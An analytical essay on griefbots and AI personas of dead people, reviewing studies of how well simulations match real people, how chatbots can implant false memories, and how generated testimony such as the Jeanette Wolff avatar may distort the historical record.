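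Real material leaves gaps of this kind even when it is much richer. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a model use the transcripts to predict their survey answers. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten, the answer could be inferred from something else the person said. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half or so, the model had to rely mostly on what people in general tend to say.

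### Who can tell the difference

Philosophers ran an early test with Daniel Dennett, a fellow philosopher, while he was alive. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on his writings, put ten philosophical questions to him and to the model, and asked people to pick his answer from a set of five. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts on his work were right 51% of the time, and readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, but ordinary research participants did little better than guessing. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

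That was an old model, but Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026 between people who know the subject and people who don't. They asked seven friends of their volunteer and five strangers to rank his real replies against simulated ones. The friends put the real replies first most often. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of him, preferred one of the simulations to his real replies. When asked to choose between big cities and small ones, he had clearly chosen big cities, while some of the simulations described the appeal of both and asked for the questioner's opinion.

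Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates likeness to a particular person from general human-likeness, and notes that a fictional character can be human-like without resembling anyone in particular. The distinction matters for posthumous personas because when visitors find a museum's van Gogh chatbot convincing, their reaction shows only that it resembles a person, and perhaps their idea of van Gogh.

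Friends are harder to fool, but they can be fooled. In Shi and colleagues' test, 114 people chatted for three minutes with someone they knew or with an imitation. The real people passed as themselves 71% of the time, and the best imitation passed 44% of the time. That imitation used a fine-tuned model with a searchable memory of the person's life. Without the memory, the same model passed 42% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. In a short chat, the imitation seems to have persuaded people mostly through its style, so a griefbot could sound right to a widow even if it had very little information about her husband.

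Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task. Twenty friends of the lead author chatted by text with two players and had to say which was really him. When the chatbot faced another friend who was imitating him, the judges chose the chatbot in 7 of 10 rounds. When it faced the lead author himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. Both results are consistent with random guessing at this sample size, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot is more convincing than his friends or less convincing than he is.

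### How well the answers match

Sounding like someone is different from giving the answers they would give, and surveys test the answers more directly. Park and colleagues first posted their work in 2024 and have since rerun it with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. They withheld each person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions, which track American attitudes over many years, and counted how often each method picked the same answer as the person.

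| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with the same material | 75.2% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview clearly helps. The 2024 version's often-quoted figure of 85% is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, not the share of answers it got right. On the newer figures, the interview method scores 87% by that calculation, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

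Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They built "digital twins", simulations of particular living people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared 164 outcomes. Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

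On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which measures how well the twins predict who will score higher than whom, averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

More recent twins did better on survey questions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 members of a German panel survey with more than 900 answers from each person. On 183 questions they had held back, the best version was 78.8% accurate by the same near-miss measure, and the best correlation was 0.59. Part of the improvement probably comes from using test questions from the same survey as the training material, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies. Adding more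 material brought diminishing returns.

I expect a griefbot's conversations to resemble the new studies more than the rest of a survey, since families rarely use one to fill in missing questionnaire answers.

Twins also tend to be closer to the average than the people they copy. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave several older models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as those people. Even with the posts, the models didn't consistently do better than generic guesses, and they did worst with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak. A simulation of an unusually quarrelsome grandmother might therefore be milder than she was. Rich interviews and a newer model reduce this problem.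 Park and colleagues' best prompted version matched the real person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a generic simulation.

### Why the scores do not carry over to the dead

All these experiments depend on a living person who can supply the right answer. Dennett answered the ten questions himself, and Park's participants filled in the survey. Nobody can do that for the woman from the factory. Her family could withhold some of her letters from the model and test whether it predicts their contents, but a model that passed could still be wrong about the things she chose not to write about.

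Her papers are also a skewed sample. Park and colleagues used an interview designed to cover a whole life, from childhood to views on current issues. A girl writing home from a munitions factory may have left out the danger to avoid worrying her mother, and a model that learned from those letters would make her sound cheerful about working there. Relatives also throw letters away, sometimes because they are revealing.

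People change their minds, too. Park's participants gave a different answer to about one question in five after only two weeks. Brunet argues that the best long-lasting simulation "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". This seems right as an ideal, but nobody can check whether a simulation of a dead person meets it, because the person didn't live to form the opinions the model is predicting.

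Families may most want to ask a griefbot what the dead person would have done, and the evidence that simulations can predict this is poor even for living people. Park and colleagues had participants play five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Giving the simulations interviews with the participants didn't improve predictions of their choices, and no prompted simulation did better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. A griefbot's opinion on whether to sell the family house therefore deserves very little weight.

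### Grounding, refusal and visible sources

Grounding means giving the model source documents and requiring its answers to rest on them. Wellyanto and colleagues came close to this by giving the chatbot retrieved messages and instructing it not to invent. After reading the logs, they judged that it seldom made up facts but also rarely used the ones it had. It brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and a friend who looked it up wasn't sure that the real author had ever been to New York. When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, the chatbot received the message but didn't pursue the topic. Instructions make unwanted text less likely but don't rule it out, and several judges complained of repetition even though the prompt forbade repeated messages.

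Park and colleagues' results give a rough error rate for answers based on a source. With the whole interview in the prompt, the model failed to match the person's answer 31% of the time, while people asked the same questions again failed to match their own earlier answers about 20% of the time. Some of the model's misses were on questions the interview never covered, so the 31% includes wrong guesses as well as misreadings. No one seems to have published the figure a family would most want, which is how often a griefbot told to keep to its sources attributes something to the dead person that the sources don't contain.

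A system could instead refuse whenever the sources don't support an answer, but this can also block good answers. Even in Pinchas Gutter's archive, a stricter threshold blocked good clips along with bad ones. In generated text, the probability of the words doesn't reliably indicate whether the sources support them, as the powder room example shows, so a second program would have to compare each sentence with the sources. Its designers would have to decide whether to allow inferences. If Park's interviews are any guide, a griefbot that gave only answers stated in its sources would refuse about nine survey questions in ten. One that also allowed inferences would refuse about half, and some of its inferences would be wrong.

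Showing the source passage beside each reply lets a reader check that "I was fourteen" comes from fact 7. This works less well when the search retrieves the wrong passage. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval often returned disconnected or outdated memories, so they built a layered memory of summaries. A passage can also be relevant without supporting the reply. A letter about the factory might appear next to the line about the powder room and make it look documented, even though the letter never mentions fear. If the reply is spoken, the system also needs a screen to show the passage.

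Spitale and Germani mention a stricter option that would let avatars say only things drawn from the person's recorded words. If "drawn from" means quoted, as it does for the Kurzweil family's Fredbot, the rule would stop the model from composing new sentences for her, but it would also leave the grandson's question about fear unanswered.

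## How generated words change mourners' memories

The griefbot's line about the powder room does little damage if the grandson soon forgets it, but if he remembers it, he may lose track of where it came from. Ten years later he could tell his children that their great-grandmother was terrified at work and hid it from her mother, and sincerely believe that she told him the story herself.

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term mnemonic distortion for an epistemic harm, meaning damage to what somebody knows, that occurs when a program's false portrayals of a dead person become "incorporated into our memory of the deceased". Her paper "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* on 3 November 2026, and SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes this definition from it. The software then partly shapes the mourner's idea of the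 person. Ward calls such software an interactive personality construct of the dead, a term that appeared earlier in the full title of Buben's *Beyond grief* (2025).

### Ward's argument

Broken into steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A simulation mixes replies that echo what the person wrote, replies that extrapolate from it, and replies with no basis in it.
2. All of them come through the same interface, in the same style and from the same apparent speaker.
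3. The mourner can't sort the accurate replies from the invented ones, and the ones she recognises make her readier to believe the rest.
4. Some of the invented claims she believes become part of how she remembers the person.
5. In time they can reshape or crowd out what she remembered before.

Ward calls the second step "boundary conflation". She illustrates the third with a biography of an author the reader already knows well. Most of the book agrees with what the reader knows, so the reader also accepts the new passages, and nothing on the page shows which of them the biographer made up.

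A griefbot is probably worse than a biography in one respect, because the replies a mourner recognises often come from information she supplied herself. Suppose a grandson asks 20 questions. Twelve are about things he typed into the file, and the program gets 11 right. The other eight are about things he never knew, and the program guesses two correctly. He can check only the first twelve, so he sees a success rate of 92% and probably assumes the rest are about as accurate, when only 25% are correct. His check mostly shows that the program can repeat what he told it. Some services do this too crudely to fool anyone. Researchers who tried several for King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* gave the bots more information about themselves and got their own phrases back in stiff, scripted replies.

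Ward adds that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models and to think a source is more capable if it responds to them. Grief can also impair thinking, which makes it harder for mourners to check even the facts that can be checked.

Ward argues that a simulation can distort the memories even of users who say they want only a feeling of closeness and don't care about information. Someone who asks a simulation of their father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, whereas a photograph of him contains no new claims. She thinks the risk of distortion depends on how the system is designed.

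The fourth step most needs evidence, and "memory" in it can mean either recollection of an event or a general picture of a person. The grandson was never in the factory, so he has no recollection of being there for the griefbot to alter, but what it generates about the factory can alter his general picture of his grandmother. If the bot described a day out that he and his grandmother took together, it could affect both.

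### What 26 users in China described

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a simulation of a dead person, by text or voice, for at least a month. They recruited participants on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning and interviewed them by audio call for 40 minutes to an hour. Half had simulated a grandparent, seven had simulated a parent, and a 17-year-old had simulated a celebrity. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, rather than a specialised griefbot service. Half had been using their bot for six months or less, and none for more than two years.

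The participants chose what to tell the bot. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend met and fell in love. Another, called S17 in the study, told the bot simulating her grandmother about warm memories, illnesses and some regrets from the grandmother's youth, but left out anything shameful to the family. That seems a decent way to treat her grandmother's privacy, but it also means the simulation started with a kinder version of her life than S17 knew to be true.

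When a reply sounded wrong, users often corrected it. A 40-year-old woman told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Others changed the subject or found an excuse for the reply. One man attributed the bot's memory lapses to his uncle's advanced age, treating a software fault as a trait of his uncle. Users can correct a reply only when they have a memory to compare it with, so their corrections can make the bot's manner more like the real person's while leaving every claim they know nothing about unchanged.

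The woman who corrected the bot's imitation of her father's speech also said she would "gradually forget" his stubborn and stern side, "because I don't want my father to become like that". Li and Lan call this idealisation. She wanted the bot to talk as he did, but was content for it to misrepresent how he treated people. Another participant felt that talking to her simulated grandmother had deepened memories that used to be vague. Li and Lan think this happened because the program keeps returning to the episodes the user entered. It presumably doesn't repeat the episodes she left out.

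Some users went on to share their present lives with the bot. One man showed his simulated grandfather new photographs of his village and felt that their relationship was continuing.

In her best-known exchange, S17 showed an old photograph to a bot simulating her grandmother. The bot described a windy day when her grandmother told her to wear her scarf, but S17 didn't want to and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. S17 couldn't recall this, and told the interviewers she didn't know whether she had forgotten a real event or the bot had made it up.

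The model could have invented the scarf from nothing. But if the photograph shows the grandmother in a scarf, the model could have made up a story to fit the photograph, which would then seem to confirm the story. S17 could ask a relative who was there that day, if there was one.

S17 reported doubt about the scarf rather than a memory of it, though writers on griefbots tend to treat it as a false memory. Doubt is a smaller change, but still a real one. The conversation left her with a question about that day that she hadn't had before and might never be able to settle.

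Interviews like these are good evidence that an experience occurs, and they show how it comes about in more detail than a questionnaire could. They can't show how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it. Mourners without chatbots idealise the dead too, and this study included none for comparison. Li and Lan also had no record of what each person remembered before using the bot. They describe a progression from stronger memories to idealised ones and finally to a mixture of real and generated ones, but this description relies on people's recollections. Li and Lan acknowledge that recruiting online may have attracted people who were comfortable with new technology, which could explain why most of them liked their bots.

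The interview questions may also have influenced the answers. The interview guide includes questions about whether users feel they are "creating new memories and stories together" with the AI, and whether it has "subtly influenced" their actual memories. A participant who had never thought about this might well start to wonder after hearing the question. This doesn't explain S17's report about the scarf, which described a specific exchange, but it makes the more general reports of blurring harder to interpret.

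### Experiments on false memory

Unlike the interviews, experiments can test whether a memory is accurate, because the researchers know what really happened. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. Those who were asked about the cars "smashing" into each other estimated higher speeds than those who heard a milder verb, and a week later they were more likely to report broken glass that wasn't in the film. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

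Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot strengthens the effect of misleading questions on memory. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. For example, one asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered on a form, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. If someone in the third group agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot told them they were right and described what the camera had probably filmed.

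| After the video | Share of the five planted details misremembered at once | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Misleading questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Misleading questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Misleading questions from a chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 planted details out of five per user, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled. The false memories lasted, and after a week the responsive chatbot's group was still more confident in them than the control group was in its own errors. The responsive chatbot's group made more than three times as many errors as the control group at first, but less than twice as many a week later, because the control group's memories got worse.

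The study's design also pushed people toward false memories more strongly than most griefbots would, because the researchers wrote errors into the questions and told the model to agree with the answers. Griefbot developers usually don't want to plant false memories, but a program that warmly agrees with whatever a mourner half remembers would behave much like the model in the study.

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which researchers slipped small errors into ordinary conversation instead of asking leading questions. They divided 180 people into five equal groups, all of which read an article. One group got nothing further, two read either an honest or a misleading summary, and two discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading version of GPT-4o. The misleading chatbot increased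 false memories and reduced how much true information people remembered. A blog post about the study, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts the increase at nearly threefold. Small errors in an otherwise accurate conversation are closer than leading questions to what a well-documented griefbot would produce.

Pictures have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people a set of images and then, after an unrelated task, showed them either the same images again or altered versions. According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie*, there were 24 images, including personal ones such as wedding photos. AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had the largest effect. The 50 people who saw them reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the 50 who saw the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in those memories. Some griefbot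 companies sell animated photographs, which are also altered pictures, so Ward's remark that an untouched photograph contains no new claims does not apply to them.

The largest effect comes from written summaries. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people an animated clip of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. A day or two later, the participants read a summary that named either the right road sign or the wrong one, and then took a test. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) gives the results for 328 people. When asked to choose between a stop sign and a yield sign, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary were right, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Guessing would have got half right, so the misleading summary moved many people to the wrong answer instead of just making them unsure.

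That gap of almost 39 points probably overstates the damage, because the accurate summary may have reminded people of the right sign. People also read the summary just before the test, and Loftus and two colleagues found in 1978 that misleading information does more harm then than just after the event. The researchers edited the false sign into the text, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of errors the model makes unprompted. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), telling people that an AI had written the summary did not change how much it misled them.

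A test like this can't easily distinguish a changed memory from deference to the text. Someone might vaguely recall a stop sign, assume the summary was more reliable, and answer "yield". The difference matters to psychologists but less for a family's history, since the grandson would pass on the same story either way.

None of these four experiments studied bereaved people talking to a simulation of someone they had lost. The participants saw a robbery, an article, pictures or a car accident, most of which had no personal meaning for them. A widow who knew her husband for thirty years can compare a bad reply with what she remembers of him, which ought to protect her. But she may want the reply to be true, she may hear similar ones every evening, and the events are often decades old. The 1978 result suggests that older memories are easier to alter.

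Older work on implanted childhood memories comes closer to a griefbot user's situation. In the "lost in the mall" experiment, researchers gave people true childhood stories from their relatives and a false one about getting lost in a shopping mall. A quarter reported a memory of the false event, and 35% did in a larger replication. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis of eight such studies with 423 participants, in which 30.4% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted the event to some degree. The false memory rate was 46.1% when the suggestion contained details from the person's own life, the procedure asked them to imagine the event, and there was no photo of it. Conversations with a griefbot can easily combine personal details with imagination. But the people in those experiments believed that the false story came from their family, while a griefbot's user knows, at least at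 first, that she is talking to a program.

### The comparison with relatives' stories

Ward accepts that people rebuild a past event from fragments and expectations each time they recall it, rather than replaying a faithful recording. A daughter's memory of her dead father changes when she imagines what he would say, or when she hears her brother's version of an old quarrel. On this view, a griefbot is one more influence among those that have always shaped how families remember. Pii Telakivi takes a similar position, describing conversational AI as a "quasi-social" partner in shared remembering, though she also discusses the risks.

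Ward replies that a simulation distorts memory by a different process, since the mourner receives content she did not write and can't easily check. This answers the comparison with imagination well, because a daughter who imagines her father's reaction usually knows that she made it up. It is a weaker answer to the comparison with the brother, because she didn't write his stories either, and she can't check them if he was the only other person in the room.

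A brother's story about their father differs from a griefbot's in who the mourner thinks is speaking. Her brother was there, and she can remember his version as his. If she later learns that he had reasons to resent their father, she can discount what he told her. The griefbot's story is presented as the father's own, so she is likely to remember it as one of the things he actually told her. To discount it later, she would have to remember which of his sayings came from the program, and people are poor at keeping track of that.

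Relatives also disagree with one another. An aunt who hears that the father was endlessly patient may laugh and bring up the broken plates. According to ScienceBlog, the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a conversational AI can instead affirm a user's false beliefs and build on them, which strengthens them. Li and Lan's participants had already left out the shameful parts and corrected what sounded wrong. A daughter who does this for a year gets her preferred account of her father back in his voice, and it may feel like confirmation from him.

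The mall experiments suggest that a story is very persuasive when it seems to come from a parent or an older sibling. No study discussed here has repeated the test with a griefbot in the sibling's place, so there is no evidence here that griefbots are more persuasive than families. Ward's argument is stronger as a claim about where a memory comes from than as a claim about how many memories are wrong. The scarf may not come from any person's memory, whereas a family legend usually starts with somebody who knew the dead man, however much it has grown since.

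People seem to keep pretence and belief apart with griefbots only some of the time, which weakens one possible defence of them. One of Li and Lan's participants felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She talked to the simulated grandmother and felt forgiven, and added, "I know it is not real". She seems to have taken comfort from the conversation without coming to believe anything new about her grandmother. The summary experiment doesn't refute the defence, because its participants took the text for an honest account of the video rather than playing along. But S17 also knew that she was talking to a program, and she still couldn't decide whether the windy day with the scarf had happened. That is a question of fact, so she couldn't simply accept it as a gesture, as a mourner can accept forgiveness.

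### Whether griefbots help people grieve

Most of Li and Lan's participants said that talking to the bot brought them relief, and one compared it to a crutch. In Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn*, a woman called Roro describes making a chatbot based on her late mother as "incredibly healing". The users in Manning and colleagues' study cared more about emotional fit than about facts, so the same reply could easily both comfort a mourner and distort a memory. These are users' own accounts, often given while they are still using the bot. Academic work on mourning has also had to rely on thin evidence. *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning* (Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, 2026) draws on press reports about actual users and interviews with potential ones. Long-term data are even scarcer. Li and Lan describe the long-term clinical effects as unclear and warn that heavy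 use could distort memory or help people avoid the loss. Some of their participants had similar fears, including a man who was afraid of coming to treat the bot as his friend and then being hurt again. Li and Lan didn't measure grief before people began using the bot, so their study can't separate any help it gave from the easing that often comes with time. A better study would measure grief and record each mourner's memories before the first conversation, repeat both steps a year or two later, and include a comparison group that had only the letters and photographs.

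## How generated speech damages the historical record

If a griefbot misleads a grandson about his grandmother, the error may never spread beyond the family. But a posthumous persona speaks to the public, so teachers, journalists and other software can repeat its errors.

### The avatar of Jeanette Wolff

In 2026 Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) presented an AI version of Jeanette Wolff (1888–1976), a Jewish Social Democrat who survived the Nazi camps and later sat in the Bundestag. *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?* (Ginsburg, 2026), an essay in the weekly *Die Zeit*, describes an elderly woman who sits rigidly with her hands clasped while two of her fingers keep twitching. In a calm, almost ghostly voice, she introduces herself as "the only female concentration camp survivor ever to enter the German Bundestag", gives her name and adds that she lost almost her whole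 family "in the Holocaust".

Wolff almost certainly didn't compose these lines, so it hardly matters whether a party employee or a language model did. The word "ever" covers half a century of elections after her death that she could not have known about. "Holocaust" became a common word in German only after West German television showed an American series of that name in 1979, nearly three years after she died, so she may never have used it about her own family.

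Both statements could still be true, but they would be the SPD's statements about Wolff, and phrasing them in the first person hides this. The body language has the same problem, because a viewer could easily take the twitching fingers for a survivor's distress when they may only be a fault in the animation.

The caption under Wolff's photograph in a *Die Zeit* essay describes her as a person full of contradictions and criticizes her clone for producing fashionable phrases. Other institutions are also planning avatars of witnesses, and the essay's subheading calls the whole undertaking a "Frevel" (sacrilege).

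### Copying a line without its label

A video can carry a notice that software made it. But someone who copies a sentence from the video into a school presentation, with Wolff's name attached, will probably leave out the notice.

Long before computers existed, people quoted invented speeches without saying they were invented. Thucydides explained in his history of the Peloponnesian War that he could not reproduce speeches word for word, so he had his speakers say what he thought the occasion demanded while keeping to the general sense of what was said. People still quote his version of Pericles's funeral speech as if it were Pericles's exact words.

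Chatbots can invent historical witnesses. For *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) collected 666 chatbot answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Some quoted witnesses or testimonies that never existed, although none of the questions had asked for quotations. There seems to be no published case of such a witness, or of a line from a museum's persona, later appearing in a book or lesson as genuine, but this could plausibly happen.

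In January 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter about a surge of fabricated images of the Nazi period on social media. Arolsen Archives' *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* describes images of supposed reunions between prisoners and their liberators, and of crying children behind barbed wire. The Dachau memorial (KZ-Gedenkstätte Dachau) illustrates its copy of the letter with a 2025 Facebook post called "The Blanket of Strangers", which shows an invented scene in the camp.

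Many of the people who make these images do it for money. Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains that the pictures provoke strong feelings and get many clicks, and that platforms pay for those clicks. According to the German text of the letter on Gedenkstättenforum (2026), the platforms' algorithms favour emotional content whether or not it is true. The signatories want survivors and their descendants protected from strangers who exploit their life stories for profit. Internazionale's *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* (2026) reports that they also asked platforms to act before users complain, label the images clearly and stop paying for them.

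### Search results and training data

An invented line can also reach people who never saw the avatar. Makhortykh (2026), in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, notes that search engines don't necessarily rank memorials' pages highly, so memorials compete for attention with sites that have more money and better search optimisation. Chatbots reduce the memorials' audience further because they answer questions directly, so users don't need to open a source.

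In a 2025 survey by Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva, 18.6% of American respondents and 12.7% of German ones said they had used a chatbot to get information about the Holocaust. The survey had 1,000 respondents in each country, so if the samples were random, the figures are accurate to within about two and a half percentage points. These figures don't show how often people use chatbots this way, whether they believe the answers, or whether any of them talked to a simulated witness.

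Suppose 200 web pages repeat an invented sentence attributed to Wolff, while one of her real speeches exists only as a scan on a single site. A historian who traced the 200 copies back to one video from 2026 would count them as one source, with no value as evidence of what she said. Language model training doesn't include this check unless developers add it, so the invented sentence has 200 chances to influence the model.

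Retrieval systems could also favour the invented sentence, because similarity scores don't depend on who wrote a passage. A persona answers current questions in modern vocabulary, so its words may match the next person's question better than anything Wolff wrote in the 1940s.

Later models could repeat a simulated person's invented words, but this is a prediction based on how the software works. Makhortykh and his colleagues point out that models can repeat errors and denialist claims in their training data, but nobody seems to have traced a simulated person's words into a later model. That would be difficult because developers rarely publish their training data. The historian Alina Bothe argued at a conference, described in the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Is AI Writing History?*, that historians urgently need to adapt source criticism, the practice of asking who made a document and why,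 to generated material.

### How accurate chatbots are about atrocities

For *High-Risk Memories?*, the researchers wrote 74 questions about the murder of Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in wartime Ukraine. They asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two people compared the answers with a baseline drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts.

| Questions | Chatbot and language | Answers that fully matched the baseline |
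|---|---|---|
| General questions about the Holocaust | Bard and ChatGPT, English | about 70% |
| General questions about the Holocaust | Bing Chat, Russian | about 20% |
| All topics | the best combinations | about 50% |
| All topics | Bard in Russian, Bing Chat in Ukrainian | about 30% or less |
| Atrocities against Ukrainians | ChatGPT, Ukrainian | 0% |

Some errors were imprecise rather than invented. When asked how many Jews the Germans killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000. The established figure is around 33,000, so the coders marked the answer as partly right. Some of Bard's errors were far worse, such as its claim that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, who collaborated with the Nazis for a time, had personally rejected Nazi ideas. Bard added false information of this kind in response to more than half of the questions it was asked.

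The researchers collected these answers in September 2023, and the companies have since replaced all the models involved, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current chatbots are wrong. The researchers also asked each question only once per chatbot and language, although a chatbot can answer differently the next time. The chatbots did better on famous events than on obscure ones, and usually better in English. This pattern is probably more durable than the percentages.

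Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, found a similar pattern in five families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked the models about claims made by deniers of the Holocaust, the Holodomor (the Soviet famine in Ukraine), the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. The models were generally accurate about the Holocaust, but on Cambodia they were inconsistent and more likely to accept a denier's framing of the question. One likely reason is that less text is available in Khmer, which makes up 0.12% of web content, compared with about 20% for English.

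So a simulated Cambodian survivor would probably need more checking than a simulated survivor of Auschwitz, and fewer people could do it.

Neither study asked a chatbot to play a person, and a perfect accuracy score would not make it safe to do so. A simulated survivor from Kyiv might recall hiding in a cellar while the Germans shot 33,000 people at Babyn Yar. The number is right, but a woman in a cellar could not have known it at the time. A historian who took the sentence as testimony would wrongly conclude that the figure was circulating in the city in 1941. Accuracy tests compare statements with events, but somebody also has to compare testimony with what the witness said and could have known.

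Evidence on chatbots that pose as historical figures is thinner. Makhortykh and colleagues refer to work on simulations of Nazi officials that whitewash their crimes. Vielfalt-Mediathek's *Holocaust als Meme* (2025), a German report on antisemitism online, treats talking avatars of the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele as false education about Nazism. The test with Daniel Dennett showed that expertise gives only limited protection against a good imitation.

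### Turning a person into present-day phrases

One critic complains that Wolff's clone talks in fashionable phrases, but two sentences of introduction are little evidence for this. Still, some measurements support the general worry. Simulations of living people tend to give more average answers than the people they copy, and chatbots have stock ways of talking about atrocities.

In the 2023 answers about Ukraine, more than half of ChatGPT's replies in English and Russian contained some moral comment. Bard often described events as "dark chapters" and ended its answers with a call to remember them so that they never happen again. A persona built on such a model could easily end its answers the same way, even though the real survivor might have drawn no lesson, or one that would embarrass the museum.

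Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025) warns that language models could standardise collective memory. The Ukrainian study complicates this, because both the facts and the moralising in chatbots' answers varied by language. Bard moralised in over 80% of its English answers about particular massacres of Poles, but only about a quarter as often when asked the same questions in Russian. On atrocities against Ukrainians, Bing Chat never moralised in English but did so in more than 60% of its Ukrainian answers. Two classes speaking to the same simulated witness in different languages could therefore hear the same soothing tone but get different facts and a different moral.

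Smoothing is the form of damage with the best evidence, and it is also the hardest to correct. A critic can correct a false date by supplying the true one. But if every sentence is something Wolff might have said, and the collection as a whole leaves out whatever was awkward about her, the critic has no single sentence to refute.

### Giving deniers a fake to point at

Deniers could expose a fabricated testimony and then argue that the real ones are fabricated too. They have done something similar with Anne Frank's diary. Around 1960 a handwriting examiner left two loose slips with ballpoint ink on them among her papers. In 1980 a West German police laboratory reported finding the ink, and deniers have cited the report ever since as proof of forgery, because ballpoint pens came into common use only after the war.

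The diary was genuine and the slips had nothing to do with its contents, yet the claim has lasted more than forty years. An archive that mixed generated replies with a survivor's recorded ones would give deniers a much stronger case, because the accusation that somebody had invented part of it would be true. This was one reason the makers of Abba Naor's recorded archive in Munich decided against synthetic answers.

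There seems to be no documented case of deniers using an exposed AI persona to discredit a real survivor, so this danger is still only a warning. The memorials wrote in their letter that users increasingly doubt even authentic historical documents. Their staff are well placed to notice this, but a letter of protest doesn't measure how much doubt has grown. Ynetnews' *When the last survivor is gone* (2026) quotes a prediction that fictitious videos about "the Holocaust that never happened" would go viral. The article's illustrations include a generated picture of a woman called Irene living on in her childhood town as if there had been no Holocaust. The picture can easily be seen as an expression of loss, but a denier could also post it without its caption.

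Some people already make such images for political ends. The memorials believe that some of the material aims to dilute the facts, swap the roles of victims and perpetrators, or spread revisionist accounts. A denier who makes a fake benefits if people believe it, and may also benefit if someone exposes it, because viewers then learn to distrust pictures of the camps.

### Novels, dramas and costumed guides

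Novelists, screenwriters and museum actors also invent speech for the dead, and few historians want to stop them. If a novelist may write a monologue for Wolff, it is fair to ask why a political party may not generate one with a language model.

Fiction can damage memory. Ulloa and colleagues use Alison Landsberg's term "prosthetic memory" for memories that people acquire from films and museums but experience as personal. They cite a critic of *Hotel Rwanda* who argues that the film can replace survivors' accounts with a version adapted for a general audience. Such memories can also form without film. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch described children in Madagascar who retold and acted out the 1947 rebellion their grandparents had lived through, until the children's memories were hard to tell from their grandparents' own.

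Readers can see from the word "novel" on a cover that the author made up the dialogue, and an actress in a documentary drama has her own face and a name in the credits. A realistic video of Jeanette Wolff saying "My name is Jeanette Wolff" lacks these signals and follows the conventions of a filmed interview. A label can supply the missing warning, but readers may forget it, as Thucydides' readers did.

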